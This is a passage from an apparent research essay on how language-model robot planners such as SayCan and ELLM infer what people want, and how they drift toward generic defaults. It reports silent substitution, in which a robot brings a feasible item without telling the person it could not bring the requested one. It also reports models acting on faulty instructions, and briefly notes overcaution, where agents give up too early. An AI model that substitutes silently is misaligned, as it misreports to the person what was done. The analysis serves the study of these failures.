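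Readers seem to rule out possibilities in a similar way. *Who is respectful* describes studies in which people read a pronoun, such as "he", that could refer to either of two people in a story. The ambiguity produced a characteristic brain response, which disappeared when the story implied that one of the two had died or left. A reader can safely rule that person out because the writer knows who has died, whereas a robot can't be sure that the person asking for a drink knows about the water.

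If she doesn't know, her request is just what it would have been with a full shelf of water, and there is still a 50% chance that she wants some. If she does know, and would not have asked if water was what she wanted, then the request shows that she wants something else. Let k be the probability that a person knows the water is out. Assume that people who want water ask only if they don't know, while people who want cola or tea ask either way. The chance that someone wants water and asks is then 0.5(1 − k). The chance that someone wants cola or tea and asks is 0.5. Dividing the first by the total gives:

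p(wants water | asked) = 0.5(1 − k) / (0.5(1 − k) + 0.5)

The same division for the other drinks gives the rest of this table.

| Chance that the person knows, k | Wants water | Wants cola | Wants tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The robot's rescaled figures are correct only in the last row. When k is below 0.4, the person still most likely wants water, even though the robot can't bring any.

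Information about the person can help the robot estimate k. If she opened the refrigerator a minute ago, k might be 0.9, which leaves a 9% chance that she wants water. If she has been at her desk all morning, k might be 0.1 and the chance about 47%. SayCan's affordance score for picking up water should be close to 0 in both cases, and the scores for cola and tea would not change either, because none of the scores measure what she has seen.

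The example also assumes that everyone who wants water and knows it is out keeps quiet. Some of them may ask anyway, perhaps hoping the robot will find water elsewhere. If k is 0.8 but only half of them keep quiet, the chance that a person who asks wants water is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%, up from 17%.

The robot still shouldn't try to pick up water that isn't there. For choosing an action that will work, a score near 0 is correct for every value of k. But it would be a mistake to treat the remaining ranking as an estimate of what the person wants. It isn't even a reliable guide to what she would accept as a replacement. Suppose she doesn't know the water is missing, and that four out of five people who want water would take tea as their second choice, while the fifth would take cola. Tea would then be the best available choice for 0.2 + 0.4 = 60% of people and cola for 0.3 + 0.1 =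 40%. Crossing out water and rescaling gives the reverse, 40% for tea and 60% for cola.

When someone makes a request, what is feasible is evidence of what she wants only if we assume something about what she knows. Participants in Chambers and colleagues' study could make that assumption because the speaker was looking at the same table they were. An affordance score alone includes no such assumption, and multiplying it by a language score doesn't add one.

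### Planning with a cooperative speaker

A planner could include the missing assumption explicitly. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built such a system, called CLIPS. It treats the person as someone who has a goal, works out a plan for herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and mentions some of the assistant's part aloud. The assistant then works backwards from what she did and said to the goals that would explain it. In simplified form:

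p(goal, plan | words, actions) ∝ p(goal, plan) × p(words | plan) × p(actions | plan)

A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be if they had a given plan. The person's actions are also evidence, because some make sense only for certain goals. Each plan has to be possible in the actual surroundings.

In one test environment, a puzzle, a person wants one of four coloured gems. Many of the gems are behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. In one case, she asks for a red key when there are three. All three may be easy to pick up, but only one fits a sensible plan for reaching the gem she is heading towards, so CLIPS fetches that one. In another case, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS brings both. In the other environment, a simulated home, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives",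 and the assistant has to infer that she needs three of each.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions. They also tested a "literal listener", which chose among all the commands that fitted the words and that the assistant could carry out in the present state, without trying to work out the person's goal. The table shows the results for 30 puzzles. Precision is the share of the assistant's helpful-looking actions that were right, and recall is the share of the right actions that it chose.

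| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, with words and actions | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal listener (the better version) | Not applicable | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative to compare, because both methods used the same instruction and the same information about what was possible in the puzzle. The words-only version also modeled the speaker as having a goal and a plan, and it selected the right help much more often. Information about which commands were possible was therefore a poor substitute for a model of why someone would give them. Like the literal listener, SayCan combines words with feasibility and has no separate estimate of the person's goal, although the two methods are not the same.

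The results for 25 problems in the simulated home were less clear. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone. The words-only version again had higher recall than the literal listener (0.96 against 0.70), but slightly lower precision (0.59 against 0.64). Much of CLIPS's advantage in the simulated home probably came from watching what the person did.

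One hundred people also judged puzzles from the first set, and on average they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67. CLIPS's estimates correlated closely with theirs (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that people interpret such requests much as CLIPS does. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that could read images, scored only 0.29, but it is now several generations old.

The tests made the inference easier than it would be in an office. The puzzles had only four possible gems, and the assistant could consider every one. The researchers had chosen the goals, and a simulated person carried on with the plan after giving the instruction. She planned from the true state of the puzzle, so she never asked for a key that had disappeared or forgot that a door was locked. This amounts to setting k to 1 in the missing-water example. A version for real kitchens would need to estimate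 what the person has noticed, and could then combine that estimate with feasibility in the same formula.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a mistake an assistant can make by treating its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. If it has not moved so far, it might conclude that the person's goal must be one that needs no help. CLIPS avoids this by updating its beliefs only on what the person does and says. A robot would make a similar mistake if it took its own abilities as a sign of what people want from it. Its gripper may be good at picking up cans because engineers gave it a lot of practice with them, but this has no bearing on whether the person in front of it is thirsty.

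### Feasible actions that nobody should carry out

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different concern in an essay about SayCan. He credits the researchers with checking whether the robot can carry out the language model's interpretation of what a person wants, but objects that nothing checks whether it should. If someone asks a robot to put the cat in the dishwasher, the robot may be able to do it, but it would be cruel and dangerous.

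The independence argument doesn't cover the case where the person really does want the cat in the dishwasher. The robot could know exactly what she wants and still have an excellent reason to refuse. The affordance score would not supply that reason. A sleeping cat would presumably score higher than one that runs away, because it would be easier to pick up.

Marcus also considers a case in which a person says "put it in the dishwasher" and the language model wrongly interprets "it" as the cat. Feasibility sometimes settles what a word refers to, as it did with the cube and the two cans. If "it" could mean a plate or the dining table, the table can be ruled out because it won't fit. But a cat fits into many dishwashers, so checking the size would leave both the cat and the plate as candidates. People would rule out the cat because they know that hardly anyone would want this and that it would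 hurt the animal.

SayCan could not have put the cat in the dishwasher, because its list of skills had none for picking up cats. A robot that accepts commands in open-ended language has no such list to prevent this, and a more accurate estimate of what it can lift would not prevent it either.

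## What people in general want and what this person wants

To refuse to put a cat in the dishwasher, a robot would need to know that hardly anyone wants one there. Language models contain a good deal of this kind of knowledge, and it shapes both ELLM's suggestions and SayCan's language score. Unlike an affordance score, this knowledge is about what people want. But it describes how common each want is, and a robot bringing someone a drink has to know which drink she wants today.

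### General usefulness is an average

Suppose that 40% of the people in an office want water, 30% want cola, 20% want tea and 10% want lime soda. With these shares, general usefulness becomes a weighted average:

general usefulness = the sum of (share of people with the goal) × (value of the action for that goal)

Suppose 40% of people want water, 20% want tea, and everyone values the drink they want at 1 and any other drink at 0. Averaged over everyone, bringing water has a general usefulness of 0.4 and bringing tea has 0.2. For a person who wants tea, bringing water has a value of 0 and bringing tea has a value of 1. The average includes her preference, but it gives each action the same score for her as for a colleague who wants water.

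The action with the highest average value can be one that nobody would have chosen. Suppose people value a drink they didn't want at 0.2 instead of 0, and the kitchen also has sparkling water, which is nobody's first choice but is worth 0.6 to everyone in the office. If 40% of them want plain water, bringing it averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is less than 0.6. Bringing sparkling water is then a reasonable choice for a robot that can't find out more.

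Averaging also hides whether wants differ between people or between days. An office's drink choices could split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% because each person wants the same drink every day, or because everyone's choice varies at random from day to day. If each person's choice is fixed, a robot that has seen her choice once can bring her the right drink from then on. If it varies at random, even a year of watching her wouldn't help the robot predict her next drink better than the shares do, so it has to ask each time.

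### How much the shares help

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. To find the total, multiply each option's probability by log₂(1 / probability) and add up the results. Four equally likely drinks give 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions it takes to identify one of them. For the shares in the example, the sum is:

0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33 ≈ 1.85 bits

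So the shares reduce the robot's uncertainty by only about 8% compared with the list of drinks alone. If the person names her drink, the remaining 1.85 bits disappear.

The shares help more with choosing a drink. A robot that picks at random satisfies 25% of people, one that picks each drink as often as people want it satisfies 30%, and one that always brings water satisfies 40%. Always bringing water therefore gains only 15 of the 75 percentage points between random choice and giving everyone the right drink. It also leaves some people worse off, such as someone who always wants lime soda and would get it a quarter of the time from the random robot.

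Knowledge of a population gradually becomes knowledge of a person as the population narrows. A robot could use the shares for people with sore throats, then for people with sore throats who drank tea yesterday, and each narrower group should give a better estimate for the person in front of it. But each narrowing requires another fact about her, which SayCan can get only from her request and ELLM can't get at all.

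### When a population prior is nearly enough

A population prior is an estimate of how common each want is, made without knowing anything about this person. It works well when people agree. If 97% of people wanted water and 1% wanted each of the other drinks, the uncertainty would be only 0.24 bits, and a robot that always brought water would be right 97% of the time. Many household matters are probably like this. Nearly everyone wants the floor dry and the laptop left on the table, and a robot that asked about each would soon annoy people.

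A strong prior about people in general is not enough when a mistake would be serious. If 99% of people can safely eat a peanut bar and 1% have a dangerous allergy, the robot should still check before handing one out.

### How far people agree about where things go

Tidying is a good subject for measuring disagreement because researchers can ask many people about the same object. For *Housekeep*, the simulator in which Du and colleagues tested ELLM, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 372 people through Amazon's crowd-working site Mechanical Turk about 268 kinds of object in 17 kinds of room. Each participant saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the places in that room into those where the object might lie before tidying, those where it belonged afterwards, and those where it was unlikely ever to be. Ten people answered for each pair of object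 and room.

Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two participants agree 60% of the time and would agree a third of the time by chance, κ is about 0.27 / 0.67 = 0.4. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which on the usual scale means κ between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. Kant and colleagues calculated this from the eight of ten answers that agreed most, so agreement among all ten was presumably lower. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment than about fruit, medicine and packaged food, which some households keep in cupboards and others keep on counters or in the refrigerator.

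Participants read in the instructions that preferences might vary and that the survey aimed to capture this diversity. The benchmark then removes most of that diversity by counting a place as correct for an object when more than half of the ten participants chose it. A place that six people chose counts the same as one that all ten chose, while a place that five people chose does not count as correct.

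In one test, an ideal agent knew the survey results and the whole layout of the house, and it put every object in a place that was correct by the majority rule. Yet on average only 64% to 65% of participants had said that the object belonged there. The rest had put that place in one of the other two groups, which shows more than a preference for somewhere else, because participants could mark several places as correct. An agent that knew exactly what these people wanted in general would still leave about one in three of them thinking that an object was in the wrong place.

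A language model's answers do not necessarily match even the majority view. Kant and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on ranking the places within a room where an object might go, with a perfect ranking scoring 1. For new kinds of object, it scored 0.42 without further training, slightly worse than a random ranking, which scored 0.46. After training on survey answers about other objects, it scored 0.81. Larger models, including the one in ELLM, have since done better without such training.

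### Why people put things where they do

In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. To compare two people's arrangements, they divided the number of shared placements by the number of distinct placements across both. The average was 0.27, which for ten objects means that two people put about four of them in the same place. The figure was 0.33 for the kitchen (about five objects) and 0.22 for the living room (fewer than four). Kitchens probably limit people's choices more, since cutlery usually goes in a drawer but a magazine could go almost anywhere.

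After each task, participants rated their satisfaction with the result. They also rated statements about four factors that might have guided them. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of a higher satisfaction rating changed when a factor's rating rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied.

| Factor | What it means | Odds of higher satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
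| Semantic coherence | Things people use together are kept together | × 3.1 |
| Spatial practicality | Things go where they best fit the room | × 3.0 |
| Habitual convenience | Things in frequent use are easy to reach | × 1.9 |
| Common-sense appropriateness | Things are where most people would expect them | × 1.6 |

Common-sense appropriateness was the only factor without a statistically significant effect. The data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in the odds to almost a tripling, so they don't show that common sense is unimportant. The four factors also overlap. For example, a mug beside the kettle is convenient, fits the room and is where most people would look for it.

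Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense rules out some places, such as the counter for food that will spoil, and that the other factors decide among the rest. More generally, a population prior seems able to remove options that almost everyone would reject, but the choice among the remaining options often depends on facts about one person, such as which pan she uses every morning.

The study also used a planner to predict each person's arrangement by weighting the four factors as that person did. For four selected participants, it put between 40% and 90% of objects where the person had put them. One of them, who gave habit the most weight, kept potatoes in the refrigerator, but the planner put them on a metal rack. The weights showed how much habit mattered to this participant, but not what the habit was. Four people are too few to show how well the method works, and all the participants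 worked with pictures of rooms instead of their own homes.

### What a few examples from the person add

If the missing information is about the person, a few facts about her should help a lot. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 96 written scenarios. Each lists some places, such as a drawer and a closet, and gives examples of where a particular person puts things. A language model then has to decide where to put objects not in the examples.

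| What the language model had to go on | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| The person's examples | 78.5% |
| The person's examples, which the model first summarised as rules | 91.2% |
| Rules that a human wrote from the examples | 97.5% |

The scenarios average three and a half places each, so random placement would be right about 30% of the time. Common sense therefore added about 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the person's examples, with the model's own summary, added another 46. Wu and colleagues found that the placements the model made without examples were sensible but unlike what the particular user wanted.

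The model still needed general knowledge to apply a person's examples to things she hadn't mentioned. In one scenario, a person keeps yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model summarised this as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, so it put black socks in the closet. Without the examples, which showed that colour mattered to her, it had put all the socks in the drawer and all the shirts in the closet.

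The gap between 45.6% and 91.2% may be larger than it would be in real homes, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of sorting rules, some of them unusual, such as keeping shirts on the sofa and other clothes in the closet. The language model was also a version of GPT-3, which is now very old. PaLM, the model in SayCan, did slightly better without examples, at 49.6%. A current model might do better, but two people with the same clothes and furniture can want opposite arrangements, and a model that gives both the same answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

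Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot, which put 85% of objects in the right place across eight scenarios. The language model chose correctly for every object the robot located. The failures came from finding, recognising and handling the objects.

### Robots that receive a preference and ignore it

Knowing a person's preference helps only if the robot acts on it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six vision-language-action models did so in a simulator. Each prompt contained a task and a preference, so the models didn't have to guess what the person wanted. The test covered 37 preferences of three kinds: how the robot moves, how it carries out a skill, and which objects or places the user likes.

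The strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when there was no preference. With a preference about movement or about how to carry out a skill, it still completed nearly all of them, but it scored 24% and 25%, respectively, for satisfying the preference. Each successful attempt earns one of four grades from 0 to 1, and a failed attempt counts as 0. An average of 25% could mean that the robot fully satisfied the preference a quarter of the time, or that it always earned the second-lowest grade. Either way, it mostly did the task as it would have without the preference. The other five models scored between 0% and 28% for each kind of preference.

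Li and colleagues then trained π0.5 on demonstrations in which the robot followed the preferences. The table shows its scores for satisfying them.

| Kind of preference | Example | Before this training | After it, in familiar layouts | After it, in new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Keep away from the stove | 24% | 85% | 43% |
| How to carry out a skill | Pick up the mug by its handle | 25% | 77% | 27% |
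| What the user likes | Prefers red objects | 19% | 85% | 21% |

The models can evidently learn to follow these preferences, but much of the improvement disappeared when the same task and preference appeared in a new layout. For two of the three kinds, the score fell almost to where it had started.

Some prompts put the preference into ordinary language or only implied it. In one, a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, which implies that the robot should use the handle. The trained model scored 43% on these prompts, and a version also trained on ordinary tasks without preferences scored 70%. Success on these prompts comes closer to understanding intent, although the prompt still contains the clue.

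The preferences in these tests had to be easy to state and to measure automatically. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in a real household, with an average of 8.35 out of 10, but nobody in the study asked the robot for something they wanted themselves. The low scores are for models that produce movements directly, and may not apply to a language model that only plans.

*LUDIUS* (2026) tests such planning. It notes that a model can appear to follow a household's rules simply because they match common custom, so it reversed the rules in 11 episodes and tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It reports cases that suggest the models can adjust to household rules when given them explicitly. Eleven episodes make a small test, but reversing the rules is a good way to tell whether a model is using what it knows about this household or about households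 in general.

### Whose wants the prior describes

A population prior also has to come from the population the robot serves. Suppose a robot learns its prior in the office where 40% of people want water and 10% want lime soda, then moves to an office where 10% want water, 20% cola, 30% tea and 40% lime soda. If it keeps bringing water, it satisfies 10% of people, while choosing a drink at random would satisfy 25%.

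The robot's uncertainty also increases. It is the sum, over the four drinks, of each drink's true share times log₂(1 / the share the robot believes). The total is about 2.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for a robot that treats all four drinks as equally likely, so a prior from the wrong population can be worse than no prior.

Household habits vary between groups. Wu and colleagues write that where things belong depends on cultural norms as well as individual taste. Fashae and colleagues expect cultures to agree more about basic safety, such as keeping cleaning chemicals away from food, than about what looks good. Their participants were adults with good English, recruited online and through institutions. A language model's prior presumably reflects people who write about their homes, and the people they write about, more than everyone else.

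The size of this skew is harder to judge in the plans a language model makes for a household. Kant and colleagues' benchmark combines its participants' answers into one majority view, and the scenarios in TidyBot vary by sorting rule, not by culture or age. A model could therefore agree closely with either one and still suit one group much better than another. To measure the difference, researchers would need to survey several groups separately and compare the same model's plans with each group's answers.

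## How agents come to favour generic choices

A robot with the wrong population prior can bring water to an office full of lime soda drinkers. But a robot can also treat everyone alike when its prior is accurate, or when nobody gave it one. Several features of SayCan and ELLM push towards such generic defaults. Some of these effects follow from the algorithms' arithmetic. Researchers have measured others, mostly in different systems, and a few remain conjecture.

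### Near ties go to the easier option

The first effect follows from SayCan's rule. Suppose someone asks for a cold drink, and the language model scores water slightly higher than cola. The water is 15 metres away and the cola is 3. Ahn and colleagues treat "find a water bottle" as a navigation skill that takes the robot to a known location, so its affordance score depends on distance.

| Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
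|---|---|---|---|
| Find a water bottle | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.281 |
| Find a coke can | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.291 |

The robot fetches cola. If the two drinks swapped places, water would score 0.320 and cola 0.255, so the robot would fetch water. Everyone who makes this request gets the nearer drink, whatever they wanted.

The option with the lower language score wins when its advantage in feasibility is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in language:

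affordance score of cola / affordance score of water > language score of water / language score of cola

Here the left side is 1.14 and the right side is 1.10, so these distances can overturn a lead of up to 14% in the language score. With drinks 5 and 10 metres away, the limit would be less than 6%. Distance does not overturn a clear request. If the person names water and the language scores are 0.90 and 0.02, water wins by 0.765 to 0.019.

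A difference this small can determine the whole plan, because once "find a coke can" is in the prompt, the language model will strongly favour picking up that can. The grasping score is more informative about feasibility than distance is, but it comes too late to influence the choice of drink much.

When the robot is choosing between objects in front of it, grasping scores can decide the choice even if the language scores are not close. If the grasping scores are 0.4 for the tea and 0.9 for the water, the robot picks the tea only if its language score is more than 2.25 times the water's.

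A language model seems most likely to give several options similar scores when a request doesn't name a specific object. In one run that Ahn and colleagues illustrate, a person asked for two sodas and the language model gave high scores to both the Coke and the Pepsi. One run isn't enough to tell how often feasibility decides between such options, but it should rarely do so when a request names an object.

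### When the requested item is out of reach

A clear request protects the person only if the robot can carry it out. Suppose she asks for tea, and the robot reaches the shelf but can't grasp the packet. The scores, again made up, might look like this:

| Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the tea | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the water bottle | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
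| Done | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

SayCan picks up the water, and the language model will then probably favour bringing it to the person. This is silent substitution, in which the robot replaces the requested action with a feasible one without telling her.

The rule allows this because it only ranks the skills and has no minimum score below which the robot should give up. "Done" can rank first when nothing else is feasible, but in a kitchen some other skill nearly always is feasible. To outrank the water in this example, "done" would need a language score above 0.45, which is unlikely while the plan is plainly unfinished.

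A minimum score would prevent this substitution, but it would be hard to set. Language scores are products of word probabilities, so a long label can have a low score even when it names the right next step. A minimum high enough to reject the water might also reject a sensible skill with an awkward name.

Stopping would not inform the person either. The skills Ahn and colleagues describe are for moving around and handling objects, and none lets the robot report a problem. One of their prompt examples ends with "tell you I'm done" instead of the usual "done", but that would only tell the person that the task had succeeded.

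The original tests were unlikely to reveal this kind of substitution, because all the food and drinks named in the 101 instructions were among the kitchen's fifteen objects. The calculation shows what the rule would do with such scores, but not how often a SayCan robot would encounter them.

### Tests with impossible instructions

More recent studies have given robots instructions that can't be carried out as stated. The results show how other systems respond to such instructions, but they don't test SayCan's rule, because most of the robots don't multiply two scores.

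Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. They took tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, and changed each instruction so that it no longer made sense in the scene. They then checked whether the robot completed the original task anyway. For instance, if the original task was to put a bowl on a plate and the new instruction named an object that wasn't there, moving the bowl to the plate would count.

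The table shows averages across the eight models, calculated from the results for each model.

| Problem with the instruction | Original task completed with a valid instruction | Original task completed despite the problem |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicts itself | 90.5% | 69.9% |
| It names something the robot can't find in the scene | 89.8% | 64.3% |
| It describes a spatial relation that is false | 89.7% | 51.0% |
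| It asks for something physically impossible | 91.6% | 46.6% |

When an instruction named something that wasn't there, the robots completed the familiar task in almost two thirds of attempts, which an observer would see as a substitution. Across all four kinds of problem, OpenVLA completed the original task 22.5% of the time, compared with 77.2% for π0.5.

A robot with a low figure may still have attempted the task. Hou and colleagues looked at cases in which a model succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the impossible one. Across the eight models, the gripper's approach to the original object in the failed attempts averaged 59% to 74% of its approach in the successful ones. The robots' movements were only 13% to 37% weaker. Many robots evidently set out to do the original task but failed, although the results varied enough that some may have given up.

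*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) suggests one reason. When the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, the robot made nearly the same movements as before. A robot like this has probably learned to associate a scene with a task, and hardly uses the words of the instruction. SayCan would at least give the missing object a low score, but the person gets the usual thing with either system.

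Hou and colleagues also tried adding a request to check the instruction and hold back if something was wrong. No model improved on all four of their measures of movement. With the added request, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the instruction was faulty, but its success with valid instructions also fell by 38.8 points, so it had become worse at the tasks in general rather than more careful.

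The experiment can't show how often robots explain themselves, because these models produce movements and Hou and colleagues did not measure refusal in words. They mention an earlier model, from 2025, trained to detect false premises and offer a clarification or correction before acting, so a robot policy can learn to respond in language.

Planners that write text can more easily report a problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested vision-language models on 1,250 images from robotics datasets, with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. Some instructions refer to a missing object, some are impossible, and some depend on something the robot doesn't know, such as "Hand me my favorite drink" when several drinks are in view. A model passed if it planned no action and either acknowledged the uncertainty or asked for clarification.

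The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot actions, did so in only 16.5%. With better prompts, the robotics model reached 93.6%, and GPT-5.4 Mini reached 88.6%. The models could evidently recognise most of these problems but did not usually act on them without the better prompts.

The right response to all 6,069 instructions is to hold back, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The high scores after prompting don't measure how often the same prompt would stop a robot from doing something reasonable. Such overcaution is a real risk. *VLN-NF* (2026) studied robots that navigate to a described object that may not exist. Without a way to report failure, such a robot may settle on a similar object or search indefinitely, but adding a "not found" action on its own can make it give up too early.

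Requests for missing objects are probably common outside the laboratory. *VLN-NF* cites research in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven attempts. A person who asks for the tea on the table may therefore want tea that is in the cupboard, and bringing the water from the table instead would be a poor guess.

### How alike language models' answers are

Substitution replaces a choice the person has already made. A language model can also narrow the choices earlier, when it suggests what to do. Researchers have measured other kinds of open-ended answers, but applying those results to goals is conjecture.

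Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as for a motto or a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers by cosine similarity, the measure ELLM uses to match captions with goals. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same family produced exactly the same motto.

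Those figures need a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have similarities of only about 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers about time will share vocabulary and subject matter. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. So the models seem to repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

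Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and a river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 answers that offered only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. The rest used less common comparisons, including a sculptor and a pickpocket. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case.

Neither study measures how varied people's answers to the same requests are, so it is unclear whether people would do any better. People have long compared time to a river, and a model that usually does so might be reproducing human habits accurately. A robot that relied on those habits would still be applying a population prior to a particular person, with the problems that causes.

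The most useful finding for choosing goals may be that one answer dominates and many others are rare. An agent that always takes the most likely answer, as SayCan does with its skills, turns an 85% share into 100% and never picks the rare answers. ELLM takes several suggestions at a time, which should help. If each suggestion independently had an 85.1% chance of being the dominant one, a set of five would include something else about 55% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because real suggestions from one model are not independent. ELLM also stores and reuses the suggestions, so a rare goal missing from the first answer may stay missing in later runs.

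Du and colleagues wanted some narrowing. Codex suggested 51 different actions in Crafter, and a wider range could easily have contained more nonsense. Household goals also differ from metaphors because a kitchen limits what anyone can sensibly do there. Very similar metaphors from two models therefore don't show that the models would suggest the same household tasks.

Prompting can increase variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write like a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers became hard to classify. A more unusual suggestion also isn't necessarily closer to what a particular person wants, which may be something as ordinary as water.

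Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements of model answers, with 25 people judging each example. Language models and models trained specifically to score answers both matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. If the same is true of household goals, a model's scores would be least reliable where people's preferences differ most.

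### Skills that nobody suggests

If the language model never suggests a goal, the agent earns no exploration reward for it and may never learn the skill. If engineers then build a robot's planner on the agent's skills, the missing skill gets an affordance score near zero or doesn't appear on the planner's list of skills at all, so the planner chooses something else when somebody asks for it.

No experiment described here shows this whole chain. It is an inference from combining ELLM with a planner like SayCan, a combination that neither Du and colleagues nor Ahn and colleagues tested.

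There is evidence for parts of this account. Codex's failure to suggest the wood pickaxe is an example of the first step. Du and colleagues also found that agents usually learned to place a crafting table and attack cows during practice, and then learned the corresponding tasks consistently. The agents usually did not learn to make a wood sword during practice, and their later progress on that task depended on how soon they happened to discover how to make one. In planning, SayCan's main tests left out drawers, which the robot handled unreliably, so a planner's options depend on earlier training.

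The affordance score can't distinguish a task that is impossible for the robot from one it has never learned. A low score might mean that a shelf is too high or that nobody rewarded the robot for reaching it. In either case, the low score makes the planner less likely to choose that task.

Even if the suggestions matched people's wants perfectly, a robot could still learn less common skills poorly. Suppose it has 200 practice attempts to divide among four drinks in different containers. It needs 50 attempts to learn to handle each container reliably, but it divides them according to how many people in the office want each drink.

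| Drink | Share of people | Practice attempts | Enough practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 40% | 80 | Yes |
| Cola | 30% | 60 | Yes |
| Tea | 20% | 40 | No |
| Lime soda | 10% | 20 | No |

The robot handles the drinks that 70% of people want and often fails with the other two. When a request is vague, this could easily determine which drink it chooses. If tea has a language score of 0.35 and an affordance score of 0.2, the product is 0.07, while water, with scores of 0.30 and 0.9, gets 0.27. The robot would probably still attempt a clear request for tea, since a language score of 0.90 multiplied by 0.2 is 0.18. With no practice, the affordance score could fall to zero, which produces the silent substitution described earlier.

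The example is deliberately harsh, because robots often transfer what they learn from one container to another. People can also break the chain at several points. Engineers could, for example, add a missing skill to SayCan's list, along with a label and an affordance function. But somebody first has to notice that the skill is missing, which is harder if the robot quietly brings water and this is logged as a completed delivery.

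### Keeping the exploration reward beside the task reward

A more direct problem can arise if an agent keeps earning its exploration reward after someone has given it a task. Du and colleagues note that exploration rewards may be used alongside a task reward or in place of one. They expect an agent to do well at the task if the exploration reward is easier to earn than the task reward and well aligned with it, meaning that the same behaviour earns the most of both. When the two rewards favour different behaviour, the agent has a reason to practise generally useful goals when it should be doing what the person asked.

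Whether an added reward can change the best behaviour is an old question in reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of added reward is always safe. It assigns each state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and pays the agent for changes in that number:

added reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

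Here γ is the discount for delay, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an episode lasts T moments and passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on to s_T. Adding up the discounted rewards gives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. The added reward therefore shifts the total for every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

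For instance, with γ = 1, an engineer might assign a potential of 1 to standing by the shelf and 0 to standing by the door. The robot earns 1 for walking to the shelf but loses 1 for walking back, so it gains nothing from a round trip. The reward can still speed up learning by guiding the robot early on towards the shelf, a promising place to go.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward depends on the state, action and next state but does not have this form, it makes the agent prefer a worse policy for some environment and task, though not necessarily in every environment.

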